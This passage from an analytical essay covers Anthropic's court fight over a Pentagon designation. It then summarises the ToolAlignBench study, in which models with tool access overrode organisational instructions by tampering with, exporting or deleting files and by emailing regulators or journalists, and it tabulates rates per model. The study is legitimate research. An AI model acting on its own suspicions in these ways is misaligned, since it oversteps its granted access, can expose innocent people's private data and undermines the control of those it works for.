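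The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

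Henderson and the majority were arguing about the difference between open refusal and secret change. If the majority's reading survives, this law will not protect a builder for stating its limits openly. That gives other companies a reason to accept every term, and perhaps to express their objections in ways the client cannot see.

The government still had a fair concern, because Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier on its own terms rather than simply decline work. The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, stated under oath that the company had proposed that officials call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. But a phone call during an operation would have been closer to a veto than a fixed rule that the department could read before signing.

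Anthropic's two restrictions also rest on different kinds of authority. A builder knows better than its client how often a model fails, so it has good reason to warn against using the model to select targets. It has no such expertise in how much surveillance Americans should accept, which is a question for Congress. Neither side got its position from the people affected. The surveillance restriction protected Americans but not foreigners, even though only Americans can vote on the matter.

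### Models that override their instructions

A builder's values can also affect a case through the model's behaviour, without anyone at the company making a decision about it. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested what models do when an organisation's instructions conflict with public welfare. It used 128 scenarios in 16 fields, such as health care and aviation safety. In each one, the model had to summarise a company's confidential documents and write an internal log, and it could also send emails and export, alter or delete files. Half of the scenarios contained signs of serious wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine, and the other half contained similar documents with nothing wrong. The researchers counted a run as an override if the model tampered with files, exported them or emailed an outsider such as a regulator or journalist. They tested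 12 models and ran each scenario five times.

| Models | Runs with an override | Runs with an email to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 27.5% | 14.4% |
| Four open models with safety training | 43.4–47.7% | 6.3–26.4% |
| Versions of those four with safety refusals removed | 28.6–68.3% | 0.3–13.6% |

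Removing the safety refusals sharply reduced emails to outsiders in two of the four open models, which suggests that safety training had encouraged those models to report wrongdoing. It did not make the models obedient in general, and two of them overrode their instructions more often in the wrongdoing scenarios. Many overrides did nothing for the public. Across all the models, evidence tampering occurred in 32.2% of runs when the documents showed wrongdoing, compared with 9.9% when they did not.

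These rates may not carry over to a government office. The tests used artificial company documents, and all the models were small or old by 2026 standards. The prompt also told the models that they could decide how to use their tools and that nobody would monitor their outputs, so some of what the researchers count as disobedience may have seemed permitted.

The results still show why a client should be wary of a model that acts on its own suspicions. Gemma-3-12B, one of the open models, emailed outsiders in 43.4% of wrongdoing runs, and the overall figures imply that it did so in about 9% of clean ones. At those rates, if an office gave it 1,000 files, ten of which contained wrongdoing, it would send about four justified reports and 93 groundless ones. Each groundless report could expose a claimant's private details or start an investigation of an innocent official.

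GPT-5-mini would avoid this, but it would also seldom warn anybody, since it contacted someone inside the organisation in only 0.5% of runs. Telling the client first, as the engineers' code describes, would be better than what either model did. None of the 12 models reliably raised concerns inside the organisation while leaving its files alone. Keluskar and colleagues argue that clients most need to be able to predict which way a model will lean. A builder can help by running paired tests like these on the client's own kind of documents and sharing the results.
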